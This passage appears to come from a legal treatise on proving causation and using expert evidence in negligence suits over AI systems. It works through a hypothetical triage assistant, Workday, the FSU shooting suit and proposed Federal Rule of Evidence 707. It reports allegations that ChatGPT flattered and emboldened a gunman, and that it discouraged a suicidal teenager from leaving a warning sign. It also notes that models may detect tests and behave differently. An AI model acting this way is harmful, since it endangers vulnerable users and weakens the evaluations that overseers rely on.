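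On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. It argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in discovery did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also argues, without relying on missing data, that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

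## Proving causation by re-running the model and comparing safeguards

The vendor's records may prove that it made a careless decision, but the patient also has to connect that decision to her injury. The vendor could admit that it should have bought a filter and still deny that the filter would have helped her. She has an advantage over someone hurt by a careless nurse, because an expert can enter her exact words into the same assistant repeatedly, with and without the filter, and count the wrong answers.

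### The three causal links

Causation in an AI case usually has three links, and each needs different evidence.

| Link | Question in the triage case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The breach made the bad output likelier | Would a careful vendor's assistant have sent her to hospital? | System log, re-runs, tests of the missing filter |
| The output changed what someone did | Would she have gone if the assistant had told her to? | Her testimony, messages she sent that evening, how she had acted on medical advice before |
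| That act produced the injury | Would treatment that evening have prevented the lasting damage? | Hospital scans, medical experts, studies of delayed treatment |

The model's opacity affects only the first row. The patient's account of what she would have done is easy to doubt, because she gives it after the event with money at stake. A text to her sister that evening, saying the clinic had told her to wait, would be more convincing. In cases about missing product warnings, many American states presume that the user would have followed a proper warning, and a court could extend that presumption to correct medical advice.

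### How to re-run the model

1. **Fix the version and settings.** The expert loads the model version, system prompt, sampling settings and retrieved documents that the log records. She then replays a few hundred other calls from the same week. If the answers differ from the logged ones more than chance would explain, she has set something up wrongly.
2. **Replay the logged input.** She feeds in the patient's words, preferably from the audio, perhaps 1,000 times, because the model chooses its words partly at random.
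3. **Sample similar inputs.** She collects messages from other callers with chest pain and breathlessness, in varied wording. Doctors who don't know which set-up produced a reply mark each one as safe or unsafe.
4. **Add the missing safeguard.** She passes the same replies through the filter that the vendor could have bought and changes nothing else. Using the same replies keeps luck out of the comparison.
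5. **Compare the failure rates.** She also counts the safe replies that the filter blocked, since the vendor will raise false alarms when the parties argue about breach.

Replaying the patient's own message shows how often the assistant mishandles it. If 600 of the 1,000 replays advise her to wait, the failure is routine, and a vendor that had tried the message a few times would probably have noticed. If only 4 do, she was unlucky, and a small test could easily have missed the problem.

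The expert should write down the messages, the marking rules and the number of runs before seeing any results. An expert who tries twenty wordings and reports only the worst result has proved little, and a judge may consider such choices when deciding whether the jury can hear the evidence.

Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes re-runs a weaker guide to how they behave in real use. Replaying real calls with the original system prompt should reduce this problem, because real calls look less like tests than invented ones do.

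Re-runs work best when the alleged fault is a missing filter or a bad instruction, because an expert can add the filter or remove the instruction in minutes. If the patient blames the examples that the vendor used for fine-tuning, the expert may be able to repeat the fine-tuning without them. Repeating the developer's pretraining would cost far more than her claim is worth.

### What a clean re-run proves

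Suppose the vendor's expert tries 300 similar messages and the assistant answers every one correctly. The vendor then suggests to the jury that the call can't have gone as the patient describes.

If the true failure rate is 4 per 1,000, each reply has a 0.996 chance of being right. The chance that all 300 are right is 0.996 to the power of 300, or about 0.30. An assistant with the failure rate found in the vendor's own test would therefore pass this re-run about 30 per cent of the time.

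The 300 correct answers are also consistent with a failure rate of about 1 per cent, two and a half times the vendor's figure. At that rate, the chance of 300 correct answers is about 5 per cent, which is where statisticians conventionally stop treating a rate as plausible. The rule of three approximates the highest plausible rate by dividing 3 by the number of runs without a failure.

| Messages tried, with no failure | Chance of that result if the true rate is 4 per 1,000 | Highest rate still plausible |
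|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30% | 10 per 1,000 |
| 750 | 5% | 4 per 1,000 |
| 3,000 | Less than 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 1,000 |

A re-run cannot refute a logged failure, because the log proves that the assistant gave the advice and the re-run only estimates how often it does so. A re-run of 3,000 messages with no failures would still help the vendor on breach, because it suggests that such failures are rarer than the pre-release test indicated. These figures also assume that the 3,000 messages are independent. Trying thirty wordings 100 times each would reveal a good deal about those wordings but little about how the assistant responds to others.

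The same arithmetic helps a plaintiff who alleges that the vendor tested too little. If the vendor tried 300 urgent messages before release and a careful vendor would have tried 1,000, the larger test would have had a less than 2 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects 4 in 1,000 messages. Experiments on the model cannot prove that the vendor would have acted on the result, so evidence of that would have to come from its release policy and from what it did about faults it found in other products.

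### But-for causation and the two filters

Without a filter, the assistant gives 4 wrong answers per 1,000 messages. Filter A would have stopped 3.5 of those 4, and Filter B 1.5. Suppose the medical experts agree that prompt treatment would have given the patient an 80 per cent chance of avoiding lasting injury.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the filter would have stopped her wrong answer | 87.5% | 37.5% |
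| Chance that prompt treatment would have avoided the injury | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the filter would have avoided the injury | 70% | 30% |

If stopping the wrong answer would have given the claimant an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the harm, a filter's absence probably caused the harm only if the filter would have stopped more than 62.5 per cent of wrong answers. She therefore proves causation if reasonable care required Filter A, but not if it required only Filter B, which could be the case if about one wrong answer in 200 led to an injury. The vendor could then safely admit that it should have bought Filter B and focus on denying that it needed Filter A.

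The calculation assumes that:

- her wrong answer was typical of the assistant's wrong answers;
- blocking it would have led to the right advice, for instance by transferring her to a nurse;
- she would have followed that advice;
- the medical chance was the same whether or not the filter would have caught her call.

The vendor will attack whichever assumption looks weakest. If there was only a 70 per cent chance that the plaintiff would have gone to hospital when told to, the chance that Filter A would have prevented the harm falls from 70 to 49 per cent, and she fails to show that causation is more likely than not. Jurors rarely do this multiplication, and standard instructions don't ask them to. If a filter stops 60 per cent of errors and there was an 80 per cent chance that she would have gone to hospital, jurors could find each link more likely than not, although the combined chance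 is 48 per cent.

American courts have used similar reasoning about drugs. In a 1995 case over whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, a federal appeals court required evidence that it more than doubled the risk. With a smaller increase, most of the affected children would have had the defect anyway. Omitting Filter A multiplies the error rate by 8 and omitting Filter B multiplies it by 1.6, so only omitting Filter A meets that standard.

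Courts are less willing to accept a percentage alone as proof of what happened in a particular case. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off the road, and she showed that only the defendant had a licence to run buses on that street. Massachusetts's highest court held that the mathematical odds were not enough to prove the bus was the defendant's.

The patient may not need the averages. Both filters check the assistant's advice, so if the log preserved the exact reply, the expert can run that reply through each filter. If Filter B blocks it, the 37.5 per cent no longer matters, the combined chance rises to about 80 per cent, and she wins even if Filter B was all that care required. If Filter A lets the reply through, her claim based on Filter A fails despite its 87.5 per cent average. She has to rely on the averages only if the reply is lost or nobody can obtain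 the version of the filter that was on sale at the time. A vendor whose past filter was weak can therefore benefit from a missing log, so a judge has reason to ask why it is missing.

### Recovering for a lost chance

Under the ordinary rule, a vendor that omits Filter B may never pay damages for the omission. On the figures used for the cost comparison, wrong answers injure 40 callers a year, and Filter B would have prevented 15 of those injuries. Unless a log shows which 15, each caller has a 37.5 per cent chance of being among them, so all 40 claims fail.

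Some American states soften this result in medical cases by treating the lost chance as an injury in its own right. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor had failed to investigate signs of stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival at the time of the negligence and that full damages for his death were $875,000. The state's highest court upheld an award of 37.5 per cent of that sum, or $328,125. If the triage patient's full damages were $500,000, a 30 per cent lost chance would be worth $150,000.

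The loss-of-chance rule probably won't reach the vendor. Massachusetts limited its decision to medical malpractice, where doctors often have good survival statistics, and most other states that accept the rule limit it in the same way. The patient could try it against the clinic, but California's appeals courts, Florida and Texas have rejected it even in claims against doctors. The House of Lords also rejected it in *Hotson* (1987), about a boy whose hospital missed a hip injury, and in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), about a delayed cancer diagnosis.

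Re-runs weaken one reason for the limit, since an expert can measure a filter's effect at least as precisely as doctors can estimate survival. The other reason is harder to answer. If every careless act that raised a risk led to partial damages, people the carelessness never harmed would collect, and courts would have to calculate damages from small probabilities in ordinary accident cases. Courts that accept the doctrine also tend to apply it only below 50 per cent, so a plaintiff with a 70 per cent case still recovers in full.

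### When a person acts between the output and the injury

Few AI outputs hurt anybody directly. Someone reads or hears them and then does something, and the defendant will blame that person.

In the triage case, the patient decided to stay at home. Her decision doesn't break the chain of causation, because the assistant exists to advise callers and they can be expected to follow its advice. The vendor can still argue that she was careless, perhaps because she ignored worsening pain overnight. In most states, a jury that agreed would reduce her damages by her share of the fault, and in many she would recover nothing if her share exceeded half.

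Suppose instead that a nurse saw the assistant's advice on a screen and could have called the patient back. American courts generally hold that a later person's foreseeable carelessness doesn't excuse an earlier person's, so both the nurse's employer and the vendor could be liable. The vendor's position depends on how good a safeguard the nurses were. Relying on them may have been reasonable if the logs show that they corrected 95 of every 100 wrong answers, but the vendor can hardly claim that a human was in control if they corrected only 2. An expert can also test the safeguard by giving nurses the same written cases with and without the assistant's advice and comparing how many patients they send to hospital.

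A third party's deliberate crime is the act most likely to break the chain of causation. Courts often treat it as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception where the chance of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a lock broken in a high-crime building can't use the burglar's free choice as a defense.

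### The Florida State University shooting

*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) directly raises the question of third-party crime. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, at a university student union in Tallahassee. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the attack, in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint, which quotes chat logs that Florida police had obtained, alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs, explained how to use them and told him when the student union was busiest. The attack began at about 11:57 a.m., within the hours ChatGPT had allegedly given.

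OpenAI denies wrongdoing. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and did not encourage harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues in court that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the parties also dispute whether the First Amendment protects the company. If OpenAI won on duty or free speech, the court might never reach causation.

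The point about public sources is an argument about but-for causation, and its strength depends on which careless act Joshi alleges. It is strong against the claim that ChatGPT supplied information, because any student could guess that a student union is busy at lunchtime, and a search engine will find instructions for a common gun. According to the complaint, the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman went back for a handgun, so advice about the shotgun can't have caused Chabba's death.

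The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT flattered Ikner and emboldened him. The availability of the same information in public sources doesn't rebut that allegation, but proving it would depend largely on evidence of what Ikner was thinking. Fox 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much the answers influenced the attack, if at all. Ikner may refuse to testify for fear of incriminating himself. A civil jury can hold a person's silence against that person, but it is less clear that it could hold Ikner's silence against OpenAI.

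Joshi's best theory is that OpenAI should have flagged the conversations for human review and alerted the police, because a library book would never have raised an alarm. An expert could test part of this theory by feeding the logged chats, in order, to a risk detector available in April 2025 and noting the date of the first alert. According to the complaint, the last conversations took place on the day of the attack, and Ikner reached the campus garage less than an hour before it began. An alert that morning would probably have come too late. Ikner had discussed earlier school shootings with ChatGPT the month before, and an alert then would have left ample time, but many students ask about such shootings.

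Joshi would then need evidence of how people would have responded to an alert, and each human decision in the chain quickly reduces the odds. To use invented numbers, if an early alert had an 80 per cent chance of being raised, a reviewer had a 50 per cent chance of calling the police, and the police had a 50 per cent chance of stopping the attack, the combined chance of preventing it would be 20 per cent. Causation would be even harder to prove for her failure-to-warn claim. The complaint calls the lack of public warnings a "substantial factor", but a notice on a website would hardly have deterred the gunman, and Chabba was on campus for work and had no reason to read one.

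If Joshi proves negligence and causation, the gunman's guilt may not reduce what OpenAI owes. In a 1997 case about a shooting in a shopping-centre car park, Florida's Supreme Court refused to let negligent defendants shift part of the damages to the shooter.

### Causation in the suicide cases

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. The main exceptions cover defendants whose conduct left the person unable to control the impulse, and those with a duty to prevent the suicide, such as psychiatric hospitals. English law is more generous to claimants. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a worker who had become depressed after a factory accident.

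In *Raine*, OpenAI states in its answer that Adam Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he got around its safeguards in breach of its terms. His history doesn't by itself defeat the claim, because negligence law also protects people who were already vulnerable, but it supports an argument that he would have died anyway. The advice to seek help is evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time. This can help OpenAI, but it can also help the family, who can ask why the safeguards stopped working.

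The family alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm and that no conversation was ever ended. If so, a re-run isn't needed to show that a detector would have caught the danger, because one did at the time. The family also alleges that when he wrote about leaving a sign for someone to find, ChatGPT urged him not to. That allegation matters more to causation than general sympathy from a chatbot would, because a relative who saw the sign might have stepped in. The hard question is whether ending the chats or alerting a parent would probably have saved him. The evidence on that will come from psychiatrists, his family and research on crisis intervention.

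### Several careless companies

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives inaccurate health information, the firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled. The victim would have one practical advantage, because anyone who has downloaded an open model can re-run the same version without the developer's help.

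More than one company can be a but-for cause of the same injury. If either a vendor's filter or a nurse's review would have stopped the bad advice, the lack of each was a cause. When companies blame each other, an expert can re-run the system, changing one component at a time. Suppose that in the week before the call, the developer carelessly updated its model and the vendor carelessly rewrote its system prompt. The table shows the number of wrong answers per 1,000 messages in three hypothetical sets of results.

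| Old model, old prompt | New model, old prompt | Old model, new prompt | New model, new prompt | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | The developer's update is the cause |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Both changes are but-for causes, since undoing either would prevent 3 errors in 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Neither is a but-for cause, since undoing one alone prevents nothing |

In the last row, each company could avoid liability by blaming the other. California's "substantial factor" test and England's material contribution exception exist largely to prevent that.

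*Summers v. Tice* (1948) addresses a different gap in the evidence. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, a pellet hit his eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he had not caused the injury. The rule could help the triage patient if the developer and the vendor had both been careless, only one of their changes had caused the harm, and the old versions no longer existed to test. She would first have to prove that both were careless, which is often the hardest part of such a case. The rule would not apply merely because several companies had worked on the product.

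*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) fits less well, because the triage patient knows whose assistant she called. In *Sindell*, women who developed cancer decades after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't identify the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court let them recover from each defendant according to its market share, partly because the companies had used an identical formula. The nearest parallel would be a vendor that routed calls among several developers' models and didn't record which one answered. Those models would not be interchangeable, so each model's share of calls would be a poor basis on its own for dividing damages. If one model took 70 per cent of the calls and got 2 per 1,000 wrong, and another took 30 per cent and got 10 per 1,000 wrong, the second would have produced about 68 per cent of the wrong answers.

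England's closest equivalent is *Fairchild* (2002), which allowed workers with an asbestos cancer to recover damages from any employer that had materially increased their risk. Later judges have kept that exception narrow, and a claimant harmed by an AI model should not count on it.

When several companies are liable, the court divides the damages. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would set each company's share according to how specific its design decisions were and how foreseeable the harm was. The division matters most when one company can't pay. Under California's rules for negligence, each defendant is liable for all of the plaintiff's economic losses but only for its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Suppose the jury awards the patient $300,000 for medical costs and lost earnings and $200,000 for pain, and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the vendor and 40 per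 cent to the developer. If the vendor is bankrupt, she can collect $380,000 from the developer.

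## Expert testimony and the tests for admitting it

Re-running the triage assistant produces thousands of replies, and the vendor's test report is written for people who can interpret an error rate. Jurors need a witness to explain both, and the judge first decides whether that witness may testify. If the judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert on breach or causation, the plaintiff usually loses without a trial.

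### Dividing the work

American courts generally require expert evidence on questions beyond an ordinary juror's knowledge. Mark Walters lost his suit against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable AI company would have done. The triage patient needs at least one expert on careful AI development and another on causation. She will probably also need a doctor to explain how a blood clot can progress overnight.

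| Expert | May tell the jury | May not tell the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who has built or tested similar products | What careful vendors do before putting a model on a medical telephone line, and how this vendor compared | That the vendor was legally "negligent", or what its managers were thinking |
| Re-run expert, usually a statistician or machine-learning researcher | How often the assistant mishandles such a call, and how often each filter would have stopped the reply | That the patient would have gone to hospital, or that the vendor should have bought the filter |
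| Specialist in emergency or lung medicine | That prompt treatment would have given her an 80 per cent chance of avoiding lasting injury | Why the assistant gave the advice |

Federal evidence rules let an expert address the question the jury has to decide, but judges usually refuse to admit a bare legal conclusion. For example, an engineer can testify that careful vendors check a model's advice to callers with chest pain and that the vendor in the case did not, but the jury decides whether that was negligent.

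The engineer and the re-run expert also have to address the same precaution. Filter B probably would not have prevented the patient's injury, so the engineer has to explain why Filter A was worth another $300,000 a year, not just say that careful vendors buy some kind of filter.

A claim against the clinic may need an expert much sooner. Many states require anyone suing a doctor or clinic for malpractice to file a supporting statement from a medical expert at or near the start of the case. That expert will have the patient's account and her hospital records but no information from the vendor.

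### Rule 702, *Daubert* and *Frye*

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party calling the expert must also show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

- will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- rests on enough facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
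- applies those methods reliably to the case.

The "more likely than not" wording dates from December 2023. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by Furman, the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, letting jurors hear doubtful experts and decide how much to believe them.

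Federal courts start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) when they judge whether expert testimony is reliable. The Supreme Court suggested asking whether the expert's method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, whether standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must also assess the reliability of testimony based on technical skill or experience. Judges may skip factors that don't suit the evidence.

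Some states, including New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, still follow *Frye v. United States* (1923), under which judges consider only whether a scientific method is generally accepted in its field. The test usually applies to novel methods, so an engineer's opinion about ordinary industry practice may not need to pass it. California has its own version for new scientific techniques, and since *Sargon v. USC* (2012) its judges must also exclude expert opinions based on speculation.

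In England, a judge decides nearly all negligence cases alone, so there is no equivalent of a *Daubert* hearing to protect a jury. The court limits expert evidence to what it reasonably needs, and experts owe a duty to the court that overrides their duty to whoever pays them. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case about a carer who slipped on ice, the Supreme Court asked whether the evidence would assist, whether the witness had the necessary knowledge and was impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge supported the opinion.

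### Four kinds of AI evidence

| *Daubert* factor | Re-run study | Benchmark comparison | Reading of the vendor's test records | Opinion on what a reasonable developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The other side can repeat it on the same version | Anyone with the questions and access can repeat it | Another expert can recount from the same files | Hard to test, except against what companies have done |
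| Peer review | Published for the general method, rarely for the study | Published for many benchmarks | Little needed | Some published standards and surveys |
| Error rate | Sampling error and marking mistakes | Sampling error, and leaked answers | Errors of arithmetic or reading | Unknown |
| Standards | A protocol written in advance | The benchmark's scoring rules | Ordinary statistics | Industry standards, many still new |
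| General acceptance | Strong for repeated sampling | Strong for ranking models, weaker for predicting behaviour in use | Strong | Often disputed |

The re-run study should do best, but it can overstate the rate of rare failures. Suppose 4 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and the doctors who mark them wrongly call 1 per cent of the safe replies unsafe. They will report about 14 failures, more than triple the true number. Running more replies doesn't fix this. Having a second doctor mark every flagged reply, without knowing the first verdict, removes nearly all the false failures if the two doctors' mistakes are unrelated. An expert who can't state the markers' error rate gives the vendor an easy objection.

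A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which researchers compare models. If the patient's expert shows that a rival assistant made 1 error on 1,000 benchmark questions and the vendor's made 4, the difference is weak evidence that the vendor's is worse. Two equally good products would split five errors at least that unevenly more than a third of the time by chance. If the rival made 10 errors on 10,000 questions and the vendor's made 40, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. *Daubert* also requires evidence to "fit" the dispute, and a benchmark of medical exam questions is a poor fit when the issue is how an assistant answers a frightened caller who leaves out half her symptoms.

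An expert who reads the vendor's test records can say what the test measured and what its result implies. For example, if the vendor tried only 1,000 messages and found 4 failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 per 1,000, and a careful vendor would have known that. The expert may not infer from the vendor's emails that managers didn't care. In 2004, a federal judge in litigation over the diabetes drug Rezulin excluded expert testimony that described the manufacturer's motives or simply narrated its documents, since jurors can read documents for themselves.

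Opinions on reasonable practice are the easiest to challenge, but they are also the most needed. Under the committee's note to the 2000 version of Rule 702, an engineer who relies on experience has to explain "how that experience leads to the conclusion reached". "I worked on such products for ten years, and this was careless" would probably fail. A stronger opinion would describe how four named products handle reports of chest pain, what the filters cost in the year of release, and why the vendor's own test should have prompted the vendor to buy a filter. Such an opinion might escape scrutiny under *Frye*, though a California judge could still exclude it as speculative.

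The requirement of sufficient facts also gives defendants a reason to resist discovery, because a gap in the records can lead to criticism of the witness, as it did for the applicants' expert in *Mobley*. The patient's lawyer should therefore ask the experts what they need before sending the document requests.

### Finding an independent expert

Ramakrishnan worries that plaintiffs will struggle to find witnesses with no ties to the industry. Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Some still hold equity in those companies, and others depend on them for access to models. A researcher who needs early access for next year's work has a reason to refuse to testify for a plaintiff, even if nobody has threatened to withdraw that access.

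American judges rarely exclude a witness for bias alone. They leave bias to cross-examination, where a lawyer can ask about any shares the witness owns. However, a court may disqualify an expert who learned the opposing party's relevant secrets while working for it, and a confidentiality agreement may limit what a former employee can say.

Experts from outside the industry can also be accused of bias. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who later testified for the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, became an adviser to the federal road-safety regulator in 2021. Elon Musk called her record extremely biased against Tesla, and critics pointed to her seat on the board of Veoneer, which made sensors for driver-assistance systems.

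The shortage of frontier specialists matters less in the triage case, where the patient needs one only if she blames the developer for how it trained the model. A hospital software engineer can describe careful practice for a triage product, and a statistician who has never worked at an AI company can test the assistant by running it 1,000 times.

One proposal is for the court to appoint its own expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 already allows this, and in civil cases the parties pay in whatever shares the judge sets. In 1996 the judge overseeing the federal breast-implant suits appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not link implants to the diseases at issue. Judges seldom use the power, and in AI cases they would have to choose from the same small pool of experts as the parties. Jurors may also defer too readily to a witness the judge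 has picked, which makes a poor choice hard to correct. English courts can go further and order the two sides to share a single expert.

Neutral testing bodies could also provide evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit METR already evaluate frontier models. Their reports could support a claim that a developer knew about a dangerous tendency, but neither is likely to test a clinic's telephone assistant. Employees of a US federal agency that tests models would generally need its permission to testify in a private lawsuit. Laboratories like those that certify electrical appliances would be better suited to products like the triage assistant, and could test for either side at a published price.

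To reduce experts' dependence on laboratories, a judge could order the defendant to give the plaintiff's expert a working account on the right model version, free or at cost, and to promise not to inspect the expert's queries. For the triage patient, generating 3,000 short replies might cost under $100, but paying doctors to mark them would cost $30,000 at two minutes a reply and $300 an hour. Access is the larger expense when an expert has to repeat fine-tuning or run a large model for weeks, and a plaintiff with a modest claim may then be unable to sue without a subsidy.

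### What courts have decided since 2025

Few judges have ruled on experts in injury suits over language models, because most of those suits have settled or have not reached that stage. The closest decisions concern other products. In September 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl let most of the plaintiffs' causation experts testify in California's coordinated suits over social media addiction. California judges may not choose between competing experts whose opinions have a reasonable basis.

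Federal judges in the same state have become stricter. In *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of a doctor who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for a man's cancer, because he had not reliably ruled out obesity as the cause. The court added that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favour of admission. The triage patient's doctor must likewise give a sound reason for thinking the clot had not already done its damage when she called.

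Using AI to prepare expert evidence has damaged it in several cases. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception, gave a declaration defending Minnesota's law against election deepfakes. It cited nonexistent articles that GPT-4o had supplied. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison* and refused to accept a corrected one because the false citations had destroyed her trust in the rest. That May, in *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a magistrate judge struck a paragraph of an Anthropic data scientist's declaration that supported the company's proposed sample size for its chat logs. The paragraph cited a real article under the wrong title and authors after Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the reference.

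Using AI doesn't always disqualify an expert witness. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a New York federal judge admitted the testimony of an engineer who, after writing his report, had asked ChatGPT about ways of fixing a tool's head to its handle. He based his opinion on his inspection and decades of experience.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York state judge was not persuaded by an expert who had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of investment losses. The expert couldn't recall what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its answer. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three different figures, between about $948,000 and $951,000. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence in advance, and that it needs a *Frye* hearing.

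These rulings bear on re-run studies that use another language model instead of doctors to mark the replies. This would cut the $30,000 bill to almost nothing, but to defend the method, the expert would have to keep every prompt, name the model version, and have doctors mark a sample large enough to measure how often the AI marker is wrong.

### The gap when nobody calls an expert

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it is much less clear that the rule covers AI output that reaches the jury without an expert. Suppose the triage vendor's operations manager testifies that an AI auditing tool reviewed a year of calls and rated 99.9 per cent of the replies safe. The manager can say that the tool ran and what result it gave, but does not know how it judges a reply. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a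 law professor who thinks American evidence rules can mostly cope with AI but have a gap here. His example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would extend the standard for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the version published in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. That evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if it would fall under Rule 702 coming from a witness. The proposed rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

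After the public comments, the committee preferred a redraft, which Furman sets out in full:

- **(a)** The rule covers a "product of artificial intelligence" offered without an expert that would need to satisfy Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The party offering it must establish the same four points.
- **(b)** That party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. "In exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof of reliability.
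- **(c)** The other side must receive reasonable notice.
- **(d)** The rule does not apply to facts that a court can accept without proof. The committee's reporter gave the example of distances on Google Maps.
- **(e)** The definition of artificial intelligence comes from a 2020 federal statute and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

Under the draft note that accompanies the text, a judge should usually find that a system's reliability has not been established if nobody can explain how it reached its result. The party relying on the result can overcome this by calling an expert on how the system was trained and producing validation studies that show a low error rate. Judges would also consider whether independent evaluators had tested the system and whether outsiders could get access to it, for example through research licences. So the triage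 vendor could not rely on its auditing tool's 99.9 per cent figure without showing how often doctors agreed with the tool.

Rule 707 would not apply to the log of the patient's call, because what the assistant told her is a fact and not an expert opinion. The rule could apply if she offered a safety filter's danger score to prove that her symptoms were an emergency, but not if she offered it to prove that the vendor's own system had raised an alarm.

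### Why the committee held the rule back

Furman reports that of the 59 written comments that arrived by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule on the ground that AI output often works like expert testimony, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem the rule addresses was already appearing, especially in criminal cases.

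Both plaintiffs' lawyers and business interests criticized the proposed rule. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that "machine-generated" would cover routine items such as GPS data, surveillance footage and electronic health records, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. Injured people depend on such records and would have to pay for an expert to introduce each one. The redraft's narrower wording largely addresses this objection. From the business side, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supported the rule's goals but argued that the rule's text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other commenters explained that a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert might look like permission to do without one.

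Several critics doubted that anyone would offer such technical evidence without an expert. Written testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing called this improbable because it would be risky for the party offering the evidence. The US Department of Justice said it would rather have no Rule 707 and thought judges could already demand an expert. A federal defender answered that her colleagues were now seeing evidence offered this way, for instance when software analyses the contents of a seized phone and infers who matters in a network of contacts. Both accounts are plausible, since a company defending a large injury claim will nearly always hire an expert, while a prosecutor with a phone-analysis report may see no need for one.

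On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to take the redraft to a mini-conference of technologists and litigators in the autumn, without publishing it for another round of comment. When its parent body, the Standing Committee, met on 3 and 4 June, the report before it recommended no action on the rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

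The autumn meeting also covered deepfakes, convincing fakes made with AI. Under the current rules, if the patient offered her own recording of the call and the vendor called it a fake, her testimony that she recognised the conversation would normally be enough to put it before the jury. Under a draft Rule 901(c), the vendor would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, and the patient would then have to satisfy the judge that the recording was more likely than not genuine. Her best support would be the telephone bill and the vendor's log. The committee had hesitated over that rule too, partly because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge.

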